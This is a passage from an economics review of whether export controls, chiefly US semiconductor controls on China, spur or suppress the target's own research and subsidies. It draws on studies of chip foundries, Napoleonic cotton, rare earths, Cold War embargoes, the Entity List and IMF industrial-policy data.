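The extra research does little to protect China in this model. The 30 per cent export tax lowers China's real income by 0.39 per cent, compared with 0.42 per cent if research could not respond. It also lowers American real income by 0.06 per cent. If the United States cared only about its own income, it would do better to subsidise electronics exports to China, by as much as 65 per cent, because larger sales would pay for more American research. If it also wanted to lower China's income, it would choose export taxes high enough to stop the trade.

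Ma and colleagues compare two long-run equilibria, so their results don't show how many years the adjustment takes. The tax in their model also applies to whole sectors, while the actual rules ban particular chips and don't restrict most electronics trade.

Miao (2024), in *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, models a narrower industry, the foundries that make advanced chips for companies that design them. Five firms, including TSMC and its Chinese competitor SMIC, first decide whether to pay for research into the next generation of chips, then where to build factories and how large to make them. They learn whether trade has broken down only after making these decisions. If it has, each firm can sell only in places where it has a factory.

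In this model, the risk of a breakdown is a reason to subsidise. Domestic taxpayers bear the whole cost of a subsidy, but in normal times foreign customers can buy some of the extra chips it pays for. In a breakdown, domestic customers get all of them. With technology held fixed and a 20 per cent risk of a breakdown, the best subsidy for the United States is 9.4 per cent of investment if two firms supply advanced chips and 19.7 per cent if only one does. When firms can also choose their research, a 35 per cent risk makes a 25 per cent subsidy optimal, the rate in the US CHIPS Act of 2022. With that subsidy, American welfare rises by 6 per cent, and faster innovation accounts for only 15 per cent of the gain.

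A US export control raises the risk of a breakdown for China, so by the same reasoning Beijing would subsidise more even if it had no military worries. But the 25 per cent figure doesn't apply to China, because a US subsidy can attract the technology leaders, TSMC and Samsung, while China has to rely mostly on firms that are behind. Miao finds that subsidies do little for firms far from the frontier.

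Miao also simulates a rule that stops non-Chinese leaders from building factories in mainland China and reduces the flow of knowledge to Chinese firms. The lost knowledge matters because a follower's research costs in the model are only 22 per cent of the leader's. But the rule also leaves Chinese foundries without local competitors whenever trade breaks down, which can help them catch up. The net effect depends on how much knowledge the rule keeps from Chinese firms, how large the Chinese market is and how likely trade is to break down.

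### French cotton under the Napoleonic blockade

The Napoleonic Wars are a cleaner test than the chip controls, because access to British goods changed much more in some parts of France than in others. In late 1806 Napoleon declared the Continental Blockade, which barred British goods from continental Europe. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász (2015) studied how the blockade affected mechanised cotton spinning, a British invention that France had been slow to adopt. France had an estimated 900 spinning jennies in 1790, compared with 18,000 in Britain. On the eve of the blockade, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London.

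The blockade mainly diverted trade rather than stopping it. British merchants moved their goods through Gibraltar, Malta, Heligoland and Gothenburg, and smugglers carried them across France's land borders. Juhász reconstructed these routes from shipping news and calculated each French department's effective distance to London, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land. The average effective distance rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. The increase was largest in the north-west, which had been closest to Britain, and much smaller in the south.

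She then compared 88 departments of the French Empire in 1803 and 1812 with the equation

*S*(*i*,*t*) = *α*(*i*) + *δ*(*t*) + *γ* ln *D*(*i*,*t*) + error,

where *S* is the number of spindles per thousand inhabitants and *D* is the effective distance to London. The term *α* absorbs lasting differences between departments, and *δ* absorbs changes that affected all of them. This is a version of difference-in-differences in which every department received some of the treatment, but in different amounts. The estimate of *γ* was 33. A department at the 75th percentile of the increase in distance gained more spindles than one at the 25th percentile, and the gap was about as large as the average department's whole capacity in 1812.

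Total capacity rose from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million. The growth was most striking along the English Channel. Near the Spanish border, where British yarn kept coming in, capacity shrank and modern mills went bankrupt. Wool spinning and leather tanning did not follow this pattern, so the war is unlikely to have favoured northern industry in general.

State support cannot explain the boom either. The army wore wool, and Napoleon disliked cotton because France had to import it. He put high tariffs on raw cotton and offered a million francs for a machine that could spin flax instead. New firms still added most of the new capacity, at least in the first three years. They presumably entered because the competing yarn had become expensive, even though the government was trying to replace the industry.

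The effect outlasted the wars. Each extra spindle a department had in 1812 because of the blockade was associated with two or three extra spindles in 1840 and five or six in 1887. By 1828 cotton goods made up 7.5 per cent of French exports, so some firms could compete abroad. But France and Britain kept tariffs on each other's cotton after the peace, and French spinners never faced unrestricted British competition at home. The published version, Juhász (2018), finds that the affected regions also had higher industrial output per person until the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

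Napoleon closed his own market, which resembles China's limits on H200 imports more than an American export ban. But Britain also had export controls, and until 1843 it prohibited the export of spinning machines and the emigration of engineers and skilled workers. The French got around these bans before the wars began. The royal government paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders, and one Toulouse entrepreneur recruited 12 engineers from Britain for a single mill. So when imports became expensive, many regions already had people who could build and run the machines. The machines were also cheap. An early jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, and most firms probably still worked their machines by hand. Juhász warns that protection can be "an extremely blunt tool" where such conditions are missing.

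### Rare earths and the companies that used them

French spinners made a substitute for the blocked product, but companies that depend on a blocked input can also learn to use less of it. In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) studied this response after China restricted its exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in magnets, batteries and catalysts.

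China mined 98 per cent of the world's supply of rare earths in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent, and it tightened the limits further after a maritime dispute with Japan. Prices rose by factors of 10 to 45. China removed the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

New mines came too slowly to help much. A processing plant in Malaysia started production in 2013, and the main American mine reopened but closed again when its owner went bankrupt. Manufacturers had more success reducing their need for rare earths. Alfaro and colleagues calculated each industry's exposure from the amount of rare earths in its products and how hard they are to replace. They used a language model to identify patents for technologies that use rare earths more efficiently or avoid them. Outside China, an industry with one standard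 deviation more exposure obtained 7.4 per cent more of these patents after 2010, and its annual export growth was 0.35 percentage points higher. Chinese industries, which still had plentiful supplies, showed no clear effect.

These figures compare industries, so they do not show that the restrictions made any country richer. In the model that Alfaro and colleagues fitted to the episode, every region outside China loses. The losses are 0.041 to 0.076 per cent of GDP if technology is fixed, but innovation reduces them to between 0.013 and 0.029 per cent.

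Whether innovation goes into saving a scarce input depends on how easily producers can replace it with others. This is measured by the elasticity of substitution, which differs from the price elasticity of demand above. If it is below one, producers cannot easily switch, so a higher price raises the input's share of their costs and makes research into using less of it more worthwhile. If it is above one, they switch to other inputs and direct their research there. For rare earths and labour, estimates range from 0.77 in transport equipment to 1.39 in textiles, and most are below one.

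Chinese AI developers appear to have responded similarly. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article on the lessons of Cold War export controls, describes companies writing more efficient code to cope with weaker chips. It also cites DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 rivalled leading American models although the company reportedly trained it on far fewer and less advanced chips. Spending on such work goes to engineers, so statistics on factories and data centres would miss it. The work may not narrow the gap with American developers if they can apply the same methods to more chips.

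The comparison with rare earths has limits. Manufacturers often need only tiny quantities of the metals, so many could pay ten times the old price while they looked for alternatives, but chips are one of an AI developer's largest costs. The surge in rare earth patents was also temporary, fading after 2015, when exports resumed.

### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

From 1949 the United States and its allies withheld military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The committee lasted until 1994, and its lists covered computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools.

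The Soviet government tried hard to evade Western export controls. In 1963 the KGB created a directorate to acquire Western technology, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents worked on this worldwide. American and West German firms helped build the most advanced Soviet chip factory. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

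Yet the Soviet Union never built an industry that could keep up with the West on its own. By the time its engineers finished copying a Western plant, the West had newer technology. Trying a new process could also make managers miss their production quotas. At one chemical plant, managers made the British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands, three turns and the direction.

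The protected-market effect was weak in the Soviet economy because enterprises took their orders from planners and hardly competed with Western firms for customers at home, so the embargo could not bring them many new customers. It took away equipment without increasing the reward for replacing it. Soviet scientists and engineers were excellent, which suggests that skill alone doesn't produce a substitute.

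CoCom probably slowed the Soviet military, and the economist Philip Hanson concluded that it was "probably" an important constraint, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. But the Soviet Union was also in an arms race and would have spent heavily on military electronics even without the embargo. The case is therefore better evidence of why spending may fail to produce technology than of whether controls increase spending.

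*Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that China is a much harder target, because its firms compete with each other, sell to a huge consumer market and have a record of improving on foreign technology in solar panels and batteries. SMIC has made 7 and 5 nanometre chips on older equipment, without extreme ultraviolet machines, although a smaller share of its chips work than of TSMC's.

### What decides whether a substitute appears

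Chinese chipmakers have a large home market to sell to. Miao puts mainland China's share of world demand for advanced chips at 22 per cent, close to the American share of 25 per cent. But chipmakers need more sales with each new generation of chips, because the equipment for a factory of a given size costs about 26 per cent more. TSMC can spread that cost over customers in most of the world, while a Chinese foundry with only the home market has to recover it from fewer buyers or from the state.

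A foundry's distance from the frontier also affects its return on investment. Among the foundries Miao studied, more than 90 per cent of technology upgrades advanced a firm by only one generation. Prices for a new generation fall quickly after its launch, but the cost of building the factories does not, so firms that arrive late earn little. TSMC is the only large foundry with consistently positive operating margins. A ban helps Chinese latecomers because they don't have to match TSMC's prices for customers who can't buy from TSMC. They still usually have to master the generations one at a time. SMIC skipped some on its way to 14 and 7 nanometres, but its capacity at those levels was at most about 5 per cent of the world total in the period Miao studied.

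Huawei is hiring former employees of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, and of American equipment companies to acquire their skills, much as French mill owners hired British engineers. But a modern chip factory needs far more specialised knowledge than a cotton mill did, and some of that knowledge comes with machines that China cannot buy.

Foreign alternatives weaken the incentive to invest in domestic production. Spinners in southern France failed because smuggled British yarn still reached their customers. Chinese chipmakers likewise lose a sale when a Chinese developer smuggles in an Nvidia chip or rents one in Malaysia. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites reports of $1 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips early in Trump's second term. Poor enforcement therefore gives Chinese AI companies more computing power but reduces Chinese chipmakers' incentive to invest.

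Controls on chipmaking machines also discourage investment, because they lower a domestic programme's chance of success. Even with imports banned, the invented programme doesn't pay for itself if that chance is below about 46 per cent. At 40 per cent, its expected return is 8.64, which is 1.36 less than its cost, so the company will go ahead only if the government contributes at least that much. Adding machine controls to a chip ban can therefore bring back the need for a subsidy that the chip ban had removed.

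## What restricted Chinese firms did with their research budgets

An export control can lead a company to do more research by removing its foreign competitors, or less by shrinking the sales that pay for research. Economists have looked for these effects in Chinese company accounts and patent records, with conflicting results. Manufacturers that lost access to certain American goods in 2007 appear to have done more research. For companies on the Entity List, some studies report an increase and others report no change or a decline. The studies disagree partly because they measure different things.

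### The 2007 rule on goods with military uses

In June 2007 BIS began to require licences for about 20 types of product that had previously needed none, if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. Sales to civilian buyers stayed legal, but many American exporters couldn't tell which Chinese companies had military ties, so they avoided the risk.

The draft rule of July 2006 covered 77 product groups in the customs statistics. Officials dropped 18 after a review in which they considered mainly how useful the goods were to the military, then how much the United States exported and whether other countries sold the same things.

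Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used the dropped products to build a comparison group. They followed about 10,000 Chinese manufacturers between 2000 and 2013. The restricted firms had imported at least one of the 59 remaining product groups before 2007, while the comparison firms had imported some of the 18 dropped groups and none of the 59. In simplified form, the equation is

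*Y*(*f*,*t*) = *βT*(*f*)*P*(*t*) + *α*(*f*) + *δ*(*c*,*t*) + error,

where *Y* is an outcome for firm *f* in year *t*, such as research spending. *T* is 1 for restricted firms and 0 for the others, and *P* is 1 from 2007 onwards. As in Juhász's equation for French cotton, *α* absorbs lasting differences and *δ* absorbs common changes, here those that reached all firms in the same county, *c*. The estimate of *β* is therefore the extra change at restricted firms.

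The restricted firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent relative to the comparison group. Their imports of the same goods from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss. Research spending rose by 49.1 per cent, patent applications by 41.3 per cent and the number of active inventors by 30.4 per cent. Patents related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1 per cent, but patents on other subjects rose too, by 41.6 per cent, which suggests that firms did more than try to replace what they had lost. The increase came mainly from firms not owned by the state. The estimates for state-owned firms are mostly positive too, but they are imprecise because there were so few of these firms.

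The 49.1 per cent figure is not the increase in the firms' total spending. Only 32 per cent of the firms reported any research before 2007, and zero has no logarithm, so Liu and colleagues used the inverse hyperbolic sine, ln(*y* + √(*y*² + 1)), which is zero when *y* is zero and close to ln(2*y*) when *y* is large. With this function, a firm that starts doing research counts as a very large proportional increase, whose size depends on the unit of currency.

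In the main estimate, the share of firms with any research rose by 3.6 percentage points and transformed spending rose by 0.395. If the accounts had used a unit a thousand times smaller, the transformation would have made every positive amount higher by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The estimate would then be 0.395 + 0.036 × 6.9 = 0.64, a rise of about 90 per cent from the same data. The rise of 3.6 percentage points doesn't depend on the unit, and it means that about one restricted firm in 28 reported research that it would otherwise not have reported.

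The spending result is also less robust than the patent result. The rise in spending was no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues matched restricted firms with comparison firms that had similar sales, growth and past research. A third method found a significant rise in spending, but not in total patents. Only the increase in patents related to the controlled goods was significant in every version.

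Industry differences between the restricted and dropped products may also distort the comparison. Electrical machinery, which includes semiconductors, was one of the two largest categories among the restricted products, while the dropped ones included many optical and surgical instruments. The main estimates allow for trends in each county but not in each industry, so a Chinese programme that favoured electronics after 2006 could look like an effect of the American rule. Controlling for each industry's trade, tariffs and concentration did not change the results much.

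### Companies on the Entity List

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found that publicly traded Chinese companies were more likely to be added to the BIS Entity List if they had high revenue per worker and large state subsidies. Such companies might have increased their research anyway, so the researchers matched each newly restricted company with an unrestricted one that had a similar estimated chance of being listed. The data cover manufacturing and information technology companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022.

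The study found no increase in research spending in the year a company was added to the list. The two matched estimates are falls of about 5 and 6 per cent. Neither is significantly different from zero, and their margins of error allow for a rise of at most about 4 per cent. A second method, which averages over all the years after a listing, is less precise, with a margin of error running from a fall of 18 per cent to a rise of 20 per cent. The study is therefore good evidence against a large immediate jump in research spending, but it can't exclude a gradual increase. The published version, *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), reaches the same conclusions.

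Hayakawa and Yang found that state subsidies to the restricted companies rose by about 23 per cent. This is some of the most direct evidence that Chinese authorities respond to controls by spending money. The increase went mainly to companies whose suppliers faced a presumption of denial when they applied for export licences. Where BIS judged applications case by case, companies instead increased their inventories by about 15 per cent, probably because they feared stricter rules later. The rise in subsidies seems to have been brief, since it was no longer statistically significant a year later.

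These subsidies may explain why research spending held steady while the companies' total assets fell by about 6 per cent. If so, the state paid to prevent a decline in research, and anyone looking only at research spending would miss this.

Huawei is not in the sample because its shares do not trade on a stock exchange, but Hayakawa and Yang give its research budget. It grew from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018, the year before the United States added Huawei to the Entity List, and to 161.5 billion in 2022. The increase after 2018 does not show that the restriction raised spending, because average growth slowed from 19 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018 to 12 per cent a year between 2018 and 2022. At the earlier rate, Huawei would have spent about 207 billion yuan in 2022, but few companies can keep up such growth, so this is a poor estimate of what it would have spent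 without the restriction.

### Why research intensity can mislead

Several studies report that companies on the Entity List spend more on research relative to their size. The usual measure is research intensity, or research spending divided by revenue or total assets. Hayakawa and Yang report that Hu and co-authors (2024) followed Chinese companies from 2013 to 2022 and found that intensity rose after a listing, while patents changed little or not at all. One estimate in the Hu study also showed a rise in spending itself, but it did not correct for how BIS selects companies for the list.

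Intensity also rises when a company shrinks faster than its research budget, and restricted companies do shrink. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, matched the Entity List with Orbis, Moody's database of company accounts. They found enough data on 149 restricted companies, both publicly traded and private, from 2012 to 2024. Over the five years after listing, revenue was on average 58 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, employment 33 per cent lower and total assets 36 per cent lower. The revenue loss grew from 35 per cent after one year to 82 per cent after five, although the five-year figure comes only from companies listed before 2020.

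Albertson and colleagues did not measure research spending, but their revenue figure shows how misleading research intensity (research spending as a share of revenue) can be. If a company's revenue falls from 100 to 42 and its research spending falls from 10 to 5, intensity rises from 10 to 11.9 per cent, although spending has halved. Intensity would fall only if the company cut research spending below 4.2.

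The same effect appears in the actual data on employment. If a company's revenue falls by 58 per cent and its workforce by 33 per cent, it has about 60 per cent more workers per unit of revenue. Albertson and colleagues found that this ratio rose, but the rise does not mean that the companies were hiring.

Dividing by assets causes a similar problem. If assets fall by 6 per cent and research spending stays the same, the ratio rises by about 6.4 per cent. Hayakawa and Yang think this may explain the increases in earlier studies. But the ratio did not rise significantly in their own data either, so they have not shown that the earlier results came from shrinking assets. Testing this would require separate figures for the changes in research spending and assets in the earlier studies' samples.

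### Patents and American partners

The Entity List's effect on restricted companies looks worse in patents than in research spending. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), identified 182 restricted companies in a worldwide patent database. It compared companies that were added to the list from 2013 to 2019 with others in the same sector that had similar patent histories. Restricted companies went on to file 9.9 per cent fewer patents. The decline was 14.0 per cent when each patent was weighted by how often later patents cited it.

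The decline came entirely from companies that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. They collaborated less with Americans after the listing. Restricted companies without such partners filed more patents overall, although in years when they filed any, the number did not change significantly. The decline was smaller for companies with the largest stocks of patents and for those in sectors where Chinese companies were already close to the American frontier.

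This suggests that the Entity List hurts research partly by cutting companies off from American co-inventors. A company that can't buy an American component may hire engineers to develop a substitute, but its engineers may be less productive without those co-inventors. The company could therefore spend more on research and produce fewer patents.

Patents are also an imperfect measure of research. Companies on the list filed fewer patents abroad, perhaps partly because they expected to sell less there. The drop in foreign filings can't explain the whole decline, because Cao and colleagues counted each invention once, at its earliest filing, so an invention that a company patented only in China still counted. Companies also keep some results secret, and research can take years to produce a patent. Hayakawa and Yang prefer to measure spending because companies can change it quickly.

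### Why the results differ

The studies cover different restrictions, companies and periods.

| Study | Restriction | Companies | Years | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Certain goods, from 2007 | Manufacturers that imported the goods or similar ones | 2000–2013 | More patents, probably more research |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List | Publicly traded | 2015–2022 | No significant change in research spending |
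| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Companies that regularly file patents | 2006–2021 | Fewer and less cited patents |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | Publicly traded and private | 2012–2024 | Large loss of revenue, research not measured |

The kind of restriction probably matters most. Firms affected by the 2007 rule lost some of their inputs, but their sales fell by only 3.4 per cent relative to the comparison group, so most of them could still pay for research. The Entity List covers far more of a company's inputs. Albertson and colleagues suggest that a listed company may make worse products, fail to fill orders or lose customers who consider it a risk. If a listed company spent a fixed share of its sales on research, as in Ma and colleagues' model, losing 58 per cent of its revenue would cut its research spending by 58 per cent. To keep that spending constant, it would need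 subsidies, savings or cuts elsewhere.

Publicly traded companies may also suffer less than private ones. Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in revenue in the first year, whereas Albertson and colleagues, whose sample includes private companies, found that revenue fell by 35 per cent within a year. Publicly traded companies can raise money from shareholders and may have better access to state support. The two results may also differ because Hayakawa and Yang counted every publicly traded company in a group as restricted if any member of the group was on the Entity List. BIS does not automatically apply the licence requirement to such affiliates, so some of them may have lost very little.

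The studies also leave out some of the companies that a restriction hurt most. Albertson and colleagues included a restricted company only if it had at least three years of accounts after it joined the list, so their sample omits companies that closed or stopped reporting soon after the restriction. If the missing companies did worse than the others, the average losses were larger than estimated. Albertson and colleagues found no significant change in the companies' ability to pay their debts, but that is partly because companies that went bankrupt could not be in the sample.

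Finally, a company's response may change over time. Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, studied publicly traded Chinese companies from 2010 to 2017. They concluded that a US restriction at first reduced innovation by lowering the quality of imported products, shrinking business abroad and crowding out research spending, but in the long run pushed companies to spend more on their own research. Liu and colleagues likewise found that the effects of the 2007 rule grew over time. Hayakawa and Yang's main estimates stop in the first year, and their year-by-year results go only one year further, so they could have missed a slow increase.

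Albertson and colleagues' data show a weak sign of such a recovery. The value of restricted companies' intangible assets, which include patents and software, fell sharply at first, then partly recovered in their fourth and fifth years on the list. The accounts don't show which intangible assets recovered, and few companies had been listed that long.

### Chinese suppliers

Companies that lose access to foreign goods may do less of the work of replacing them than their domestic suppliers do. Liu and colleagues used Chinese tax invoices to find domestic companies that sold controlled types of goods to the restricted importers. They compared 1,321 of these suppliers with 677 companies that sold the dropped types of goods to the comparison firms. The suppliers' patents related to the controlled goods rose by 361 per cent, while their other patents did not rise significantly.

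The percentage is so large because these suppliers had previously filed an average of only about 0.02 related patents a year. The rule added 0.07, or one extra patent a year for every 14 suppliers. Their research spending did not rise significantly. They may have redirected existing research towards the controlled goods, in which case the topics of Chinese research changed more than the amount.

The invoices also date from 2014, seven years after the rule, so some suppliers may have won their customers only because they had developed a substitute for an American product. Liu and colleagues' sample would then favor suppliers that had already succeeded, which would exaggerate the effect of the controls on a typical supplier.

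Cao and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect for the Entity List. They used patent citations to trace which fields of technology build on which others. When restricted companies were important in a field, patenting rose modestly in the fields it built on. Patenting fell in the fields that used its technology and among unrestricted Chinese companies in the same field. A control can therefore encourage research at companies that might supply a substitute while discouraging it among the restricted companies' customers and competitors.

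Restricted companies turn to Chinese suppliers. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, traced business relationships before and after Chinese companies joined the Entity List or two similar US lists. The companies ended more relationships with American suppliers and began more with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. The protected-market argument predicts that Chinese suppliers will gain these customers, but the data cover only who trades with whom, not how much the Chinese suppliers sold or whether they did more research.

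Some of the lost American business also went to companies in other countries. Crosignani and colleagues found that revenue rose at non-American companies that already supplied the restricted companies, especially those in countries allied with the United States. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, found much the same for chipmaking machines. They studied monthly trade from January 2017 to August 2024 and four rounds of US controls on chips and related goods between 2020 and 2023.

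The controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21 per cent. Exports of chipmaking equipment to China from other producing countries rose by 66.2 per cent, or about $11.45 billion, compared with the annual average before the controls. The increase was 139 per cent for the European Union and 65 per cent for Japan. The controls therefore coincided with more spending on imported equipment. Some Chinese chipmakers may have bought early because they expected further restrictions. Those that could buy Dutch or Japanese machines had less reason to pay for research into Chinese ones.

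After the 2007 rule, by contrast, Chinese firms imported less of the controlled goods from all countries combined. The firms had fewer alternatives abroad, which may be one reason they did more research of their own.

### American suppliers

The controls also cost American companies money. Crosignani and colleagues identified 156 publicly traded American companies whose Chinese customers were added to one of the lists. In the 20 days after the announcement, their shares returned 2.5 per cent less than a standard model of the stock market predicted. The average loss in market value was $857 million, and the total was about $130 billion. The suppliers' revenue later fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent relative to similar companies that also exported to China, but they did not significantly reduce their capital expenditure. Over the next three years, they failed to replace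 the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

Lower revenue could also reduce American research, as it does in Ma and colleagues' model. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and investor calls since 2017 at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries, and found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. But demand for AI chips grew very quickly in these years, and rising sales elsewhere could have hidden the effect of losing Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues also addressed a different question, comparing exporters that lost customers with similar exporters that did not.

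These losses may increase public spending in the country that imposes the controls. Crosignani and colleagues argue that the United States may need to support demand for the products it bars companies from selling to China, and they see the CHIPS Act of 2022 as consistent with this. Unlike the increase in the contest model, this one would not depend on the rival's reaction.

### What comparisons between Chinese firms leave out

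Almost all of these estimates compare restricted Chinese companies with unrestricted ones. If a control leads Beijing to support the whole chip industry, both groups gain, and the comparison misses the shared gain. In Liu and colleagues' equation, the term *δ* absorbs any such gain that reaches all firms in a county.

Comparing restricted companies with unrestricted ones can greatly understate the effect of a control. Suppose that a control prompts a national programme, and that research rises by 25 at each restricted company and by 20 at each unrestricted one. The comparison gives an effect of 5, although the control raised research at every company by at least 20. The comparison can also overstate the effect. If the government moves research grants worth 10 from each unrestricted company to a restricted one, the comparison gives an effect of 20, although the total has not changed. The 23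 per cent rise in subsidies that Hayakawa and Yang found could therefore be new public money, or money that would otherwise have gone to other companies.

Unrestricted companies are also an imperfect comparison because the controls affect them too. Crosignani and colleagues found that after one Chinese customer was added to a list, American suppliers ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on it. They also began 60 to 68 per cent fewer new relationships with Chinese companies. The suppliers may have feared that other customers would resell the goods to restricted companies or be added to the list later. The studies underestimate the increase in research at restricted companies if unrestricted companies react by doing more research, and underestimate any decrease if they react by doing less.

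State support for the industry began before the controls, as FDD points out. The Chinese equipment maker Naura received $1.3 billion in 2021, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. CSIS also argues that China made its greatest progress in sectors without export controls. Comparing companies within China removes the effect of everything they have in common from the estimate. This helps to exclude long-standing state programmes, but it also excludes shared new programmes that the controls may have caused.

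The strongest evidence of an increase in research also comes from goods that were very different from frontier AI chips. The 2007 rule covered products that had previously needed no licence, and most of the firms that imported them had reported no research. An AI developer that loses access to Nvidia chips can't produce a replacement with its own research budget, so it is more likely to respond by spending on rented compute, Chinese chips and more efficient software.

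## Whether governments match each other's subsidies and military budgets

Comparing governments might show what Beijing did for all Chinese companies, something that comparisons among those companies cannot show. It can also test whether governments react to each other's spending at all, as Richardson assumed in his equations. Economists have looked for such reactions in industrial policy since 2009 and in military budgets over much longer periods. Most of them measured how one government responds to another's subsidies or arms, so their results are more relevant to escalation after an export control than to the control's direct effect.

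### The IMF's count of industrial policies

*Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis* (Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund paper, covers 34,248 measures that governments took between 2009 and 2023. The data come from Global Trade Alert, a database of government actions that change how domestic companies fare against foreign ones. About 85 per cent of the measures favour local firms. Most are subsidies, and the rest include tariffs, local-content rules and export restrictions. China, the European Union and the United States account for about 53 per cent of the total.

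The researchers tested whether a country adds measures for a product when other exporters of that product already have many. In simplified form, the equation is

Δ*M*(*c*,*p*,*t*) = *βO*(*c*,*p*,*t* − 1) + *α*(*c*,*t*) + *γ*(*p*,*t*) + *θ*(*c*,*p*) + other factors + error,

where Δ*M* is the change in the number of measures that country *c* has for product *p*. *O* is the average number that the other exporters had a year earlier, with larger exporters counting for more. The terms *α*, *γ* and *θ* absorb whatever affects a whole country in a given year, a product worldwide in a given year, or a particular country's lasting treatment of a product.

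The estimate of *β* was −0.31 for 2009–2015. Taken literally, each extra measure among the other exporters was associated with 0.31 fewer new measures at home. The estimate stayed negative in every overlapping period up to 2014–2020, then rose to 0.16 in 2015–2021 and 0.45 in 2017–2023, the last period. Governments used to avoid products that others already supported, but later they supported those products too. Evenett and colleagues see this change as a sign of tit-for-tat.

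The change came too early for the 2022 chip controls to have started it. A statistical test dates the turning point in the total number of measures to November 2019. The pandemic began soon afterwards, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Both events made governments worry about foreign supplies, whatever their rivals were doing.

### What the coefficient measures

The regression counts measures, so a small grant to one company weighs as much as a whole phase of the Big Fund. A government that doubles the budget of an existing programme may not change the count.

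The term *γ* creates a less obvious problem. Let *A* be the average number of measures for a product across all exporters, weighted by their exports. If a country has *m* measures and a share *s* of world exports, the average among the others is

*O* = (*A* − *sm*)/(1 − *s*) = *A* + *s*(*A* − *m*)/(1 − *s*).

*A* is the same for every country, so *γ* absorbs it. What remains of *O* is close to zero for a small exporter. Suppose *A* is 10 and a country has 5 measures. If it supplies 20 per cent of world exports, the others average 11.25, but if it supplies 0.1 per cent, they average 10.005. The estimate of *β* therefore depends mostly on large exporters, and on whether those with fewer measures than the rest catch up. Catching up is a form of matching, but the regression does not show which countries they are matching. *The Return of Industrial Policy in Data*, an earlier IMF paper by Evenett,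 Jakubik and colleagues (2024), left product-level terms out of a similar regression because *O* varies so little between countries.

The positive result also weakens when the 2025 paper separates rich countries from the rest. After 2020 the coefficient is 0.022 for advanced economies and 0.017 for emerging and developing ones, a group that includes China. Neither is statistically significant. Both were clearly negative before 2020, so governments seem to have stopped avoiding products that others support, but it is much less certain that they now seek them out.

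Evenett and colleagues attribute the reversal to measures that governments justified by national security or the resilience of supply chains. They used a language model to classify the motives in official descriptions of the measures, and the security and resilience group is the only one with a positive coefficient after 2020. But that coefficient fell from 0.011 before 2020 to 0.004 afterwards. The coefficients for climate and competitiveness measures were negative and became more so. Since matching did not increase in any of the three groups, the reversal may come from measures to which the model assigned no motive.

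Some of the matching may not involve spending. Export restrictions grew from 7 to 22 per cent of the measures that governments justified by national security or geopolitics. If one country limits its exports of a mineral and another responds by limiting its own exports of it, the regression counts this as matching, although neither has spent anything.

According to Evenett and colleagues, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) used language models to study some 3 million Chinese government documents from 2000 to 2022. The number of new industrial policies in these documents rose until 2017–2018, then levelled off or fell slightly. Chinese authorities therefore don't appear to have responded to the Huawei restrictions of 2019 by issuing more policies, though they may have put more money behind each one. The documents end too early to show much about the October 2022 rules.

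### How often one subsidy follows another

The 2024 IMF paper contains a simpler test. For each subsidy that China, the European Union or the United States introduced between January 2021 and December 2023, it checks whether the other two subsidised the same product within a year.

| First to subsidise | China follows | EU follows | US follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | – | 93% | 82% |
| European Union | 66% | – | 72% |
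| United States | 55% | 74% | – |

The average is 73.8 per cent, but governments that subsidise often would produce the same figure without reacting to each other. If a government subsidises a product *r* times a year on average, at random and regardless of what others do, the chance of at least one subsidy in the next 12 months is 1 − *e*^(−*r*). With *r* = 1.34, that chance is 73.8 per cent. To show that governments react, researchers would have to compare the table with how often each government subsidises the same products when no other government has just done so.

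The timing is slightly better evidence. China followed 37 per cent of American subsidies with its own within six months, 55 per cent within 12 and 60 per cent within 24. If Chinese subsidies came at random at a constant rate, 37 per cent within six months would become 60 per cent within 12 and 84 per cent within 24. The actual subsidies are more concentrated in the first months, which could mean either that officials reacted quickly or that China subsidised some products very often and others hardly ever.

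China, the main target of US export controls, was the least likely of the three to follow an American subsidy. This may partly reflect slower reporting, since Evenett and colleagues note that information on subsidies in emerging economies tends to come out late.

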